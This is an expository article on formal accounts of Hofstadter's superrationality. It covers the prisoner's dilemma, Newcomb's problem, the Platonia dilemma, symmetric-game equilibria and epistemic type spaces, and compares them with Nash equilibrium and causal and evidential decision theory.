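# Formal accounts of superrationality and how they compare with counterfactual decision theory

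## What is superrationality, and why does it need a formal account?

Superrationality is a way of reasoning for people who face the same choice, cannot communicate, and each know that the others reason as they do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed it in June 1983 in his *Scientific American* column. He held that such people should expect to reach the same decision, and that each should therefore pick the option that is best for her if everyone picks it. This conflicts with standard game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The conflict is clearest in a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

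### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Two suspects sit in separate cells. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

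Game theorists call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and they replace the prison sentences with numerical payoffs. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner’s Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, took his numbers from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
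| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player wants only to make her own number as large as possible. In the one-shot version, the players choose once, without knowing each other's choices, and never meet again, so neither can reward or punish the other later.

A does better by defecting, whatever B does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. B can reason the same way, so both defect and each gets 1, when each could have had 3 if both had cooperated. To reason this way, A needs to know only her own payoffs and nothing about how B thinks.

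Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player gains by changing her own choice while the others' choices stay fixed. Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, writes the condition as follows. Let σᵢ be the strategy that player i chooses, σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone else, and uᵢ player i's payoff. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy τᵢ,

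uᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ).

The definition holds the other players' strategies fixed by using the same σ₋ᵢ on both sides. Mutual cooperation fails the test because either player could move from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. The two outcomes where only one player cooperates fail because the cooperator could move from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection passes because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

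The prisoner's dilemma is a symmetric game, which means that both players have the same actions and the same payoffs for them. If A does x while B does y, A gets what B would get by doing x while A does y. The outcomes in which both players do the same thing form the diagonal of the table, where the payoffs are 3, 3 and 1, 1.

### Hofstadter's argument

Hofstadter (1985) reprinted the June 1983 column, with a postscript, in *Metamagical Themas*. He argues that if people have only reasoning to go on, and reasoning yields an answer to their problem, then the answer cannot depend on who does the reasoning. He compares this to long division, where a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. A valid argument has to convince every rational person who follows it, because otherwise its conclusion would be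 "a matter of preference, not of necessity."

In the table, A and B face the same problem from the same position, so if reasoning leads A to cooperate, it leads B to cooperate too, and likewise for defecting. This rules out the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects. Each player can work out that they will both cooperate or both defect before she knows which it will be. She prefers mutual cooperation, which gives her 3, to mutual defection, which gives her 1, so she cooperates, and so does the other player.

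Hofstadter's reasoning differs from the dominance argument in which payoffs A compares. In the dominance argument, she holds the other player's choice fixed and compares payoffs within each column of the table, 5 with 3 and then 1 with 0. Hofstadter has her compare the payoffs on the diagonal, 3 and 1, where both players make the same choice.

Hofstadter's argument for cooperation requires each player to be rational and to rely on the others being rational, on their relying on everyone else to be rational, and so on without end. He calls reasoners who rely on each other in this way superrational. He acknowledges that the definition is recursive, since part of being superrational is believing that one is among superrational thinkers. His argument therefore gives a superrational player no reason to cooperate with someone who simply follows dominance, and she does best to defect against such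 a player.

Hofstadter knew that "if I choose C, then everyone will choose C" sounds like a belief in telepathy, and he spent several pages arguing that it isn't. He asks the reader to picture the other players' answers already on the table in sealed envelopes. If they were answers to the division problem, and you checked your work and corrected your own answer from 49 to 39, you would conclude that the envelopes had contained 39 all along, without imagining that your correction had changed them. Likewise, he argues, a player who decides to cooperate should conclude that the envelopes already contain C's. She should also see that defecting undermines its own rationale, because a defector hopes to be the only one, and the surer she is that the others think as she does, the less reason she has to hope so.

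### The contest

Hofstadter tried the game on twenty friends. He wrote to each, asking for a single letter, C or D, which would serve as that person's move against each of the other nineteen. *Scientific American* would pay them in dollars according to the table above. He told them to consult no one and to try to make as much money as they could for themselves, without caring about beating the others.

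| Number who cooperate | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $57 | – |
| 19 | $54 | $95 |
| 11 | $30 | $63 |
| 6 | $15 | $43 |
| 0 | – | $19 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the others do. If j of the other nineteen cooperate, a player earns 3j dollars by cooperating and 5j + (19 − j) by defecting, so defecting earns j + 19 dollars more, which is at least $19. But if all twenty defect for this reason, they get $19 each instead of the $57 each they would get if they all cooperated.

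Hofstadter expected most of his friends to cooperate, but fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15. Several defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel had lost sleep over the question and wanted to cooperate, but he couldn't justify it. He reasoned that his choice would not affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat theirs as already fixed. Martin Gardner, the magazine's longtime columnist on mathematical games, called it a "horrible dilemma". He could defect to maximize his money, expecting others to do the same, or cooperate to maximize his satisfaction and hope that others would too. When he tried to anticipate people who were anticipating him, he got caught in an endless regress. Hofstadter reports that he defected "with a sigh of regret."

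Even the players who cooperated did not do so because of the argument for superrationality. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather have bought the Brooklyn Bridge than sold it, and Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Hofstadter considered these the wrong reasons.

The contest was a loose test of superrationality. The letter described the recipients as "all about equally bright", but it did not tell them that everyone was perfectly rational and that everyone knew this. Hofstadter later wished he had added a paragraph saying so. The result is still awkward for him, because his argument assumes that valid reasoning convinces any rational person who follows it, and able people who thought hard about the problem, including Axelrod, were not convinced. He can answer that they did not meet the argument's conditions,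 but an exact statement of those conditions would help in judging that answer.

### What the argument leaves open

Abram Demski notes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. Hofstadter worked from a few examples, including the prisoner's dilemma and the Platonia dilemma, in which twenty people may apply for a prize that goes to an applicant only if nobody else applies. A formal account has to specify at least two things that the examples leave vague.

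A formal account of superrationality has to specify, among other things, what each player believes about the others. The payoff table doesn't include these beliefs. Assuming that the others "are rational, as I am" doesn't settle them either, since two people who both follow dominance also consider themselves rational and are exactly alike. An account has to say in what respect the players are alike, how sure each is of it, and what each believes about the others' beliefs. These details can decide the outcome, as in a game that Hofstadter describes, invented by the logician Bob Wolf. Twenty people each sit in front of a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person pushes, those who held back get nothing. A player may hesitate to make the seemingly obvious choice of holding back, because one of the nineteen others might waver. Each of them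 may have the same worry about the player, and may waver more because of it. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt". If each of the others independently pushes with probability q, holding back is worth 1,000 × (1 − q)¹⁹ dollars on average, which falls below $100 once q passes about 11 percent. So a player who thinks each of the others is 85 percent likely to hold back still does better to push.

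Hofstadter's column also gives no rule for what a player should suppose would happen if she chose differently. The case of Scott Buresh, one of the twenty friends, shows that this is a separate matter from what she believes. Buresh assumed that everybody went through the same mental process as he did. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he inferred that about a third of the group would cooperate. He then worked out his earnings against six or seven cooperators and defected. But he held the number of cooperators fixed when he compared his two options, and Hofstadter objected that he should have let it vary with his own choice. They disagreed about what to hold constant when evaluating an action one may not take.

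Everyday language blurs two ways of considering the possibility that one defects. One is to treat defecting as evidence about other things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Someone who tosses it and sees heads becomes more confident that the next toss will land heads. The first toss doesn't affect the second, but it is evidence about the coin, which both tosses share. The other way is to suppose the act were different and ask what would then have happened. If the first toss had landed tails, the second would presumably have landed just as it did.

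A choice can also be evidence of something it does not affect. Gardner's 1974 column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* gives an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One carried a gene that kills in early middle age and also inclines people towards scholarship. The man would rather be an academic than a baseball player. If he learns that he will choose academia, he has reason to fear that he has the gene. But choosing baseball instead would not change his father or his genes. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to take up baseball to avoid the disease.

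Suppose A is in the same position. She is confident that B thinks as she does, and she expects both of them to cooperate. If a friend who knows her well convinces her that she will in fact defect, she will conclude that B will probably defect too, and she will expect a payoff of 1. Now suppose instead that she hears no such news, still expects B to cooperate, and asks what she would get if she were to defect. B is in another room making his own decision, and if his choice would stay the same, she would get 5. With the same view of how B thinks, she values defecting at 1 if she learns that she will defect, and at 5 if she only asks what would happen if she did. Cooperating is worth 3 to her, which falls between the two.

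A statement of the form "if A were the case, B would be the case" is a counterfactual, and even with counterfactuals the answer is not automatic. As Fourny points out, the definition of Nash equilibrium has one built in: had a player picked another strategy, the others would still have picked theirs. He reads Hofstadter as replacing it with a different one, on which the others would have switched as well. Hofstadter's own text can be read either way. The passage about the envelopes concerns news, since only the player's picture of the contents changes. Yet he also has her reason "I'd rather have $57 than $19, so I'll choose C", as though both sums were hers to choose between. (There is a logical worry here too, because if reason really does dictate C, then supposing that it dictated D is like supposing that 507 divided by 13 is 49.)

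### Newcomb's problem

When Gardner gave Hofstadter his answer, he remarked that the contest was like Newcomb's paradox. The physicist William Newcomb thought of the problem, and Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast your choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it forecast that you would take both. The contents are now fixed, so taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, whatever it holds. But people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million, and people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. According to Gardner's column,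 of the first 148 readers who wrote to *Scientific American* about the puzzle, 89 would take only the opaque box and 37 would take both.

Two theories of rational choice developed around this disagreement. In evidential decision theory (EDT), you judge an act by the outcomes you should expect on learning that you perform it. In causal decision theory (CDT), you judge an act by what it would cause, holding fixed everything it can't influence. The prisoner's dilemma is closely related to Newcomb's problem, since a player who thinks like you is in effect a predictor of you, and her choice plays the same role as the predictor's decision to fill your box or leave it empty. Fourny adds that the usual statement of Newcomb's problem is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the prediction would have been if you had chosen otherwise.

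## Which choice counts as superrational in a given game?

Hofstadter's rule is to pick the option that is best for you if everyone picks it. In *Superrational types*, Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018) first state this rule in terms of payoffs alone, then ask what a player would have to believe to follow it.

### The best outcome on the diagonal

Suppose that all the players in a game have the same finite set of actions. Tohmé and Viglizzo call an action a* superrationally justifiable if, for every player i and every action a,

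uᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ uᵢ(a, …, a).

Each side of the inequality describes an outcome on the diagonal, where all the players do the same thing. Everyone's action therefore differs between the two sides, whereas only one player's action differs in the definition of Nash equilibrium. A superrational profile is a diagonal outcome that gives every player the highest payoff available on the diagonal. In the prisoner's dilemma, the diagonal payoffs are 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, so mutual cooperation is the only superrational profile.

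The same definition appears under the name "Hofstadter equilibrium" in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017). The economist Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, calls it a "simple Kantian equilibrium", after Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only on maxims you could will everyone to follow. But Roemer thinks people reach such an outcome through solidarity and through trust built up by experience, not through reason alone, and that the rational solution in a truly one-shot game is still Nash equilibrium. So one can accept the definition and still reject Hofstadter's argument for aiming at the outcome it picks out.

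### Why every symmetric game has a superrational profile

In a symmetric game, players who all choose the same action get the same payoff. If everyone plays a and any two players swap roles, their actions stay the same, but by symmetry their payoffs swap, so the two payoffs must be equal. Each action therefore has a single payoff that everyone gets if everyone plays it. Since there are finitely many actions, at least one gives the highest such payoff, and any action that does is superrationally justifiable for all the players at once.

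Players may also randomize. A mixed strategy σ gives each action a probability, and each player draws her own action independently of the others. She judges the result by her expected payoff, the average of her possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If everyone uses σ, the swapping argument again shows that everyone has the same expected payoff, F(σ). Since there are infinitely many mixed strategies, we need to show that a best one exists. F is a polynomial in the probabilities, so it is continuous. The probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the set of mixed strategies is closed and bounded. A continuous function on such a set always reaches a maximum, and if everyone uses a σ that maximizes F, the result is a superrational profile in mixed strategies.

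Playing one action for certain is a special case of a mixed strategy, so randomizing can never lower the best payoff on the diagonal. In some games it adds nothing. One is Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can go straight or yield. Tohmé and Viglizzo use these payoffs:

| | B goes straight | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | −10, −10 | 1, −1 |
| **A yields** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

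If both drivers go straight with probability p, each expects

−10p² + p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = −10p².

The middle terms cancel because a driver is as likely to go straight alone, for 1, as to yield alone, for −1. The expected payoff is highest at p = 0, so superrational drivers both yield and get 0. This is not a Nash equilibrium, since either driver could get 1 by going straight while the other yields. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 0.1, but each then expects −0.1.

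### When randomizing beats cooperating

Hofstadter checked whether randomizing helps in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects

3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

This rises all the way from 1 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1, so certain cooperation is best.

That answer depends on the size of the payoffs. Let R be the payoff of mutual cooperation, P that of mutual defection, T that of a lone defector and S that of a lone cooperator. The expected payoff on the diagonal is

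F(p) = Rp² + (T + S)p(1 − p) + P(1 − p)².

At p = 1 the slope of this curve is 2R − (T + S). If T + S is more than 2R, the slope is negative, and both players gain by cooperating with probability slightly below 1. If T + S is at most 2R, then F(p) is at most R − (R − P)(1 − p)², which never exceeds R, so certain cooperation is best. The threshold is 2R because when only one player defects, each is equally likely to be the defector, so each gets (T + S)/2 on average. If that average exceeds R, both players do better when their choices sometimes differ.

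In the standard table, T + S is 5, below the threshold of 6. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, each player's expected payoff from cooperating with probability p becomes 1 + 5p − 3p², which peaks at p = 5/6 with a value of 37/12, or about 3.08. At that probability, both players cooperate about 69 percent of the time, exactly one cooperates about 28 percent of the time, and both defect about 3 percent of the time.

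Randomizing earns only slightly more than 3, but that is enough for formal versions of superrationality to give different answers for this game. Fourny allows only pure strategies and uses only the ranking of payoffs, so comparing 1 with 1,000 is no different from comparing 1 with 2. On that approach, changing the payoff of 5 to 7 doesn't change the game, and superrational players cooperate. Hofstadter did consider randomizing, so the mixed version follows his column more closely, even though its superrational players defect one time in six.

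Roemer proves that such a mix is efficient, meaning that no other pair of independent strategies is better for one player without being worse for the other. His proof covers any symmetric game in which a player always gains, or always loses, when the others raise their strategies (here, their probabilities of cooperating). Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma some other pair of probabilities were better for both players. The player who cooperates more often under that pair would do better still if the other player raised his probability to match hers. Both would then be using the same probability and doing better than under the superrational mix, which is impossible because that mix is the best probability for both to use.

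### The Platonia dilemma

In the Platonia dilemma, superrational players have a chance of winning only if they randomize. Hofstadter imagines that an oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever sends a telegram with their name on it. If two or more people reply, or nobody does, nobody gets anything. The players may not contact each other or agree to share the prize.

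Nobody wins if everyone sends a telegram or if everyone holds back. Each player gets zero in both cases, so the two outcomes tie for best on the pure diagonal, and both are superrational profiles in pure strategies by Tohmé and Viglizzo's definition. Nash equilibrium gives little guidance because every outcome in which at least one player sends is an equilibrium, including the one in which all twenty do.

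Suppose instead that each of n players sends with probability p. A given player wins if she sends and the other n − 1 do not, which has probability p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The derivative with respect to p is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻²(1 − np), which is positive when p is below 1/n and negative between 1/n and 1. So the best common strategy is to send with probability 1/n. With twenty players, each rolls a twenty-sided die and sends only if one chosen face comes up. Somebody then wins with probability (19/20)¹⁹, or about 38 percent, and each player's chance is just under 2 percent. As the number of players grows, the chance that somebody wins falls towards 1/e, or about 37 percent.

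Many people objected to Hofstadter that a player whose roll comes up bad has no reason to respect it. She certainly gets nothing if she holds back, so she might as well send anyway. Hofstadter replied that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. He suggested imagining a button that rolls the die and then, depending on the result, irrevocably sends the telegram or doesn't. The button removes the temptation to ignore a bad roll, but it doesn't show that a player without a button should resist that temptation. A better reply is to apply the superrational argument again. If a bad roll is a good reason for her to send anyway, it is also a good reason for everyone else who rolled badly, so all twenty send whatever they rolled.

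Hofstadter also ran a milder version, the Luring Lottery, for his readers. The prize was a million dollars divided by the total number of entries, and a reader could claim any number of entries on one postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people would think about it seriously. If so, each should have rolled a 6,667-sided die and entered once if the right face came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. Of the more than 2,000 people who wrote in, most claimed a single entry, but fourteen claimed a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol of zeros), which reduced the prize to practically nothing.

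### Games that reward mismatching

Restricting attention to the diagonal can lower players' payoffs when the best outcomes lie off it. In Tohmé and Viglizzo's simplest example, two players each choose a or b, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. The two matching outcomes are the pure superrational profiles, while the two mismatched outcomes are the pure Nash equilibria. If both players choose a with probability p, each expects 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. This mixed superrational profile is also a Nash equilibrium, but each player expects only half of what a guaranteed mismatch would give.

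The comparison makes Nash equilibrium look somewhat better than it is. The game has two equilibria in which the players choose different actions, but the players have no basis for deciding which of them should play a. Two people in identical positions who cannot communicate can reach one of these equilibria only by luck, and their best common strategy is for each to toss a coin.

Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2017), in *Experiment-inspired comments on John Roemer's theory of cooperation*, give a practical example of such games: a good meal may require one person to hunt and the other to gather. Suppose that each gets €100 if they divide the tasks, €10 if both choose the first and €6 if both choose the second. If superrational players are limited to pure strategies, both choose the first task and get €10 each. Even the best shared mixed strategy gives each an expected payoff of only about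 €54. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre conclude that symmetry alone does not justify considering only the diagonal, where both players make the same choice. They suggest that the players might share a maxim instead of an action, such as "do the opposite of what your opponent does." But players who choose simultaneously and cannot communicate cannot follow that maxim, because neither knows what the other is choosing.

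Players in the Platonia dilemma can do better if they can pool their randomness. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (Istrate, 2020) describes a procedure in which the players are numbered from 1 to 20 and each announces a random whole number. The remainder when the sum of these numbers is divided by 20 determines who sends the telegram. Everyone runs the same program, somebody always wins, and each player's chance of winning rises from just under 2 percent to 5 percent. However, the procedure breaks Hofstadter's rule against contact and requires each player to have a distinct number.

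Finding the best mix can also be very hard, even though one always exists. Istrate shows this with a game that can be pictured as two players each naming someone from a list of people. Each player gets 1 if the two people named are different and know each other, and 0 otherwise. If k is the size of the largest group on the list in which everybody knows everybody else, the best payoff from a common mixed strategy is 1 − 1/k. With just two people who know each other, this is the mismatching game, and the formula gives 1/2. Finding k is a famous problem in computer science, and no known method stays fast as the list grows. For some games, Hofstadter's premise that ideal reasoners all arrive at the answer therefore assumes they have a great deal of computing power.

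### Ties between equally good actions

Every action in a superrational profile is superrationally justifiable, but players who each choose such an action do not always reach a superrational profile. Tohmé and Viglizzo show this with a symmetric game in which two players each choose a, b or c. Each player gets 3 if both choose a or both choose b, 2 if both choose c, and nothing if their choices differ.

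Actions a and b both meet the definition. If one player chooses a and the other b, both have followed it and both get 0. If each tosses a coin between a and b, they match half the time and expect 1.5 each, which is less than the 2 each would get if both chose c. Action c is also the only one that can be identified from the payoffs alone, yet the definition rules it out. Allowing mixed strategies doesn't help, because the best common strategies are still to play a for certain or b for certain.

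The loss grows quickly with the number of players. Istrate calculates that if k players choose at random among r tied actions, and any mismatch gives everyone zero, their expected payoff is the best payoff divided by rᵏ⁻¹. With two tied actions, this halves the payoff for two players and divides it by more than half a million for twenty.

Fourny avoids the problem by considering only games without ties, and suggests adding a little noise to the payoffs of other games. If (a, a) yields 3.01 and (b, b) still yields 3, everyone should choose a. This works only if all the players see the same noise. In a real tie there is no noise, so they would need something outside the payoffs, such as a convention or an option that stands out, and Hofstadter's argument supplies neither. Hofstadter argues that reason leads everyone to the same answer, but reason provides no basis for choosing between two equally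 good answers.

### Games without symmetry

An asymmetric game may have no superrational profile. In Battle of the Sexes, for example, two people want to spend the evening together, but A prefers boxing and B prefers ballet.

| | B: boxing | B: ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **A: boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A: ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

On the diagonal, where both players choose the same action, A does best if both choose boxing, and B does best if both choose ballet. No action is best for both, so none is superrationally justifiable. Randomizing does not change this. If both choose boxing with probability p, A expects 1 − 2p + 3p² and B expects 2 − 4p + 3p². Both curves open upwards, so the points where their slopes are zero, p = 1/3 for A and p = 2/3 for B, are minima. Tohmé and Viglizzo mistakenly call them maxima. A's expected payoff is only 2/3 at p = 1/3. The maximum for each player is 2,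 which A reaches at p = 1 and B at p = 0. The players still want different values of p, so Tohmé and Viglizzo's conclusion that there is no superrational profile is correct.

Renaming the actions changes the result. Suppose each player chooses between "my favourite" and "the other's favourite". The game is now symmetric, so it must have a superrational profile. The players meet only if they choose different labels, which makes this another mismatching game. The best common strategy is to toss a coin, which gives each player an expected payoff of 0.75.

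According to Istrate, Roemer used this relabelling on a variant in which a player gets 1 for going alone to her favourite event. The pure superrational profile then sends each player to her favourite event alone, although both would be better off together at either event. Istrate finds this unintuitive and would have them toss one shared coin to decide where both go. In the table above, that would be worth 1.5 to each. Whether this couple has a superrational choice, and what it is, depends on whether "doing the same thing" means going to the same place or following the same rule about whose taste to favour, which the payoffs do not determine.

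## How do type spaces express the belief that others are like oneself?

The payoffs can single out an action, but a player who follows Hofstadter's rule must also believe that the other players are like her. Tohmé and Viglizzo describe this belief with tools from epistemic game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), this field studies how assumptions about players' beliefs and rationality influence their choices. The main tool is the type, a description of what a player believes about the others' actions and types.

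### Beliefs about beliefs

The economist Harsanyi (1967) introduced types in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* to avoid an endless regress. Suppose two sellers compete on price and neither knows the other's costs. The first seller needs to estimate the second's payoffs, because they affect what he will charge. Harsanyi calls this estimate a first-order expectation. But the second seller's price also depends on what he thinks her payoffs are, so she needs a second-order expectation about his first-order one, then a third-order expectation about his second-order one, and so on without end. The number of expectations grows quickly with the number of players. Each of the twenty people in Hofstadter's contest would need 19 first-order expectations and 361 second-order ones.

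The same regress arises when players are unsure about each other's actions, which is where Martin Gardner got stuck. Harsanyi's solution is to imagine that chance has drawn each player from a population of people of different types. Each player knows her own type and assigns probabilities to the types of the others. A type includes a player's beliefs, so her belief about another player's type is also a belief about what he believes, including what he believes about her beliefs, and so on.

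Here is a small example for the prisoner's dilemma, in which A and B each have two possible types.

| Type | What a player of this type believes |
|---|---|
| a₁ | 80 percent likely that B cooperates and is of type b₁; 20 percent likely that B defects and is of type b₂ |
| a₂ | certain that B defects and is of type b₂ |
| b₁ | certain that A cooperates and is of type a₁ |
| b₂ | certain that A defects and is of type a₂ |

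If A is of type a₁, she thinks B is 80 percent likely to cooperate. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that B is certain she will cooperate, and an 80 percent chance that B is certain she thinks him 80 percent likely to cooperate. The four rows of the table determine her beliefs at every level.

In general, let Tᵢ be the set of player i's types, and let A₋ᵢ and T₋ᵢ be the possible combinations of the other players' actions and types. Let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over X. A type space of the kind that Tohmé and Viglizzo use consists of these sets and, for each player, a function

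fᵢ : Tᵢ → Δ(A₋ᵢ × T₋ᵢ).

If player i is of type t, then fᵢ(t) gives her beliefs about what the others will do and what types they are. Her own action does not appear in it.

### A space with room for every belief

The four types in the table leave out almost everything a player could believe. For example, none of them fits a player who thinks B is 60 percent likely to cooperate. A universal type space has no such gaps. Meier (2006) explains in *Finitely additive beliefs and universal type spaces* that every other type space maps into a universal one in exactly one way that preserves the players' beliefs.

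It isn't obvious that such a space exists, because its types must cover all beliefs about those same types. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, credit Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet with the first general construction for beliefs expressed as probabilities. Lawrence Moss and Viglizzo later clarified and generalized it using coalgebras. In this setting, a coalgebra is a set with a function from it into something built out of the same set. A type space is an example, since its functions take types to probability distributions over actions and types. The universal space exists as the "final" coalgebra of this kind, the one into which every other maps in exactly one way. A general theorem about final coalgebras then implies that every possible belief about the others' actions and types belongs to exactly one type in this space.

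Tohmé and Viglizzo need a single set of types for all players so that they can say two players are of the same type. In a symmetric game, every player faces the same number of opponents with the same actions, so one universal type space can be used for all of them.

### The superrational type

Tohmé and Viglizzo call a type t superrational if, for some superrationally justifiable action a, a player of type t assigns probability 1 to every other player being of type t and playing a. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only superrationally justifiable action is to cooperate, so a player of superrational type is certain that the other player is of her own type and will cooperate.

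The definition of t refers to t, but it is not viciously circular, because a type space can have t as its only type, with f(t) being the certainty that the other player cooperates and is of type t. A player of type t is then certain that the other player will cooperate, certain that the other player is certain that she will cooperate, and so on through every level. Hofstadter's definition of superrational thinkers was recursive in the same way, and the type space gives that recursion a definite meaning.

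We can also define a type d whose holder is certain that the other player *defects* and is of type d. She is just as sure that the other player is like her. Type d fails to be superrational only because defecting is not a justifiable action. The belief that others are like oneself therefore does not favour cooperation over defection, so the definition has to require a justifiable action separately.

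A player's type also does not specify her own action, so Tohmé and Viglizzo use a Bayesian strategy, a rule that assigns an action to each type a player might have. A superrational Bayesian strategy assigns to every superrational type the action that a player of that type expects from the others. It can assign any action to the remaining types.

It follows that if a game has exactly one superrationally justifiable action a, and every player is of a superrational type and uses a superrational Bayesian strategy, then everyone plays a. The proof is that each player expects the others to play some justifiable action and plays that same action herself, and a is the only justifiable one.

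The theorem can fail if two actions tie. In the earlier game where two players get 3 if both choose a or both choose b, A may be certain that they are both of the type that expects a, while B is certain that they are both of the type that expects b. A then plays a and B plays b, so each gets 0. Each is wrongly certain that the other is of the same type. If they were right, they would play the same action despite the tie. When only one action is justifiable, the universal space contains only one superrational type, so superrational players cannot make this mistake about each other.

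The result carries over to mixed strategies if players have beliefs about the probabilities that others use. This matters for the Platonia dilemma, where the pure actions tie but the best mixed strategy is unique. Each of the twenty superrational players is certain that the other nineteen will send with probability 1/20, and also sends with that probability.

### How the conditions compare with those for Nash equilibrium

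Tohmé and Viglizzo admit that these conditions look stringent, but point out that Nash equilibrium also needs strong assumptions about what players believe. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) worked out these assumptions in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*. They first observe that if each player is rational, knows her own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium. A rational player maximizes her expected payoff given her beliefs, so if she knows what the others will do, she makes the best choice against it, which is all that Nash equilibrium requires. "Knowing" again means assigning probability 1.

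Tohmé and Viglizzo describe these conditions as requiring players to assume that the others are also rational. This is stronger than the observation requires, since the players must be rational but need not know that the others are.

Equilibrium requires more when players are unsure of each other's actions. With two players, Aumann and Brandenburger show that their expectations about each other form a Nash equilibrium if each knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. If B thinks A might take some action, he can infer that it is one of her best replies to what she expects of him, because he knows her payoffs, her expectations and that she is rational. A can reason the same way about B. With three or more players, the expectations must also be common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), and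 the players' probabilities may differ only because their information differs.

In these results, a mixed strategy represents what others expect of a player who picks a definite action, whereas a superrational player who uses a mixed strategy actually randomizes.

For pure strategies, the conditions for the Nash and superrational outcomes are very similar, since in both cases each player is certain what the others will do. A Nash player chooses her best reply, while a superrational player chooses the same action as everyone else. This supports Tohmé and Viglizzo on the beliefs, because a superrational player need not be surer of the others' actions than a Nash player is. It does not support the superrational rule for choosing an action, which is where the two accounts differ.

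### Beliefs as sets of possible states

*An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, by Brandenburger and Keisler, models beliefs without probabilities. A player's state is her action together with her type, and her type determines which states of the other player she considers possible and which she rules out.

Tohmé and Viglizzo adapt this model to any number of players. A player of a superrational type now considers only one situation possible, in which all the others share her type and play the same superrationally justifiable action a. She is in a superrational state if she also plays a. If everyone is in a superrational state and a is the only justifiable action, they play the superrational profile. The rule for choosing is no longer a separate assumption, because the definition of a superrational state includes the player's action.

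With beliefs of this kind, no space can contain every possible belief. Suppose A and B have two actions each and B has one type. B then has two states, which form three non-empty sets, so A needs three types, one for each belief she could have about B. A then has six states, which form 63 non-empty sets, so B needs 63 types instead of one. That gives B 126 states, so A needs 2¹²⁶ − 1 types, and the process never ends.

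Infinite spaces don't help, because by Cantor's theorem even an infinite set has more subsets than members. Brandenburger and Keisler restate a proof that Brandenburger gave in 2003. One player, A, has no more states than the other, B. B's states form more non-empty sets than B has states, and so more than A has states. At least one of those sets therefore matches none of A's beliefs.

Brandenburger and Keisler also prove a stronger result. Even if a model has to cover only the beliefs that players can state in first-order logic, a standard formal language, it must leave some of them out. Their argument resembles the liar paradox. A person's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. Suppose A believes that B's assumption is "A believes that B's assumption is wrong." If she does believe it is wrong, then she must think it describes her correctly, so she doesn't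 believe it is wrong. If she doesn't, then she must think it describes her incorrectly, so she does believe it is wrong.

Tohmé and Viglizzo avoid the problem by allowing a player to consider only finitely many states possible at once. An infinite set has no more finite subsets than it has members, so the counting argument no longer applies, and existing theorems about coalgebras supply a universal space. The construction is still long, and Abramsky and Zvesper note that it needs a second infinite sequence of levels after the first. Brandenburger and Keisler's own solution uses topology and limits beliefs to compact sets, which need not be finite.

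Models that use probabilities avoid the problem in a similar way, by restricting which sets of states have a probability. Meier shows that if every set of states must have a probability, and probabilities have to add up only across finitely many disjoint sets, there is no universal type space.

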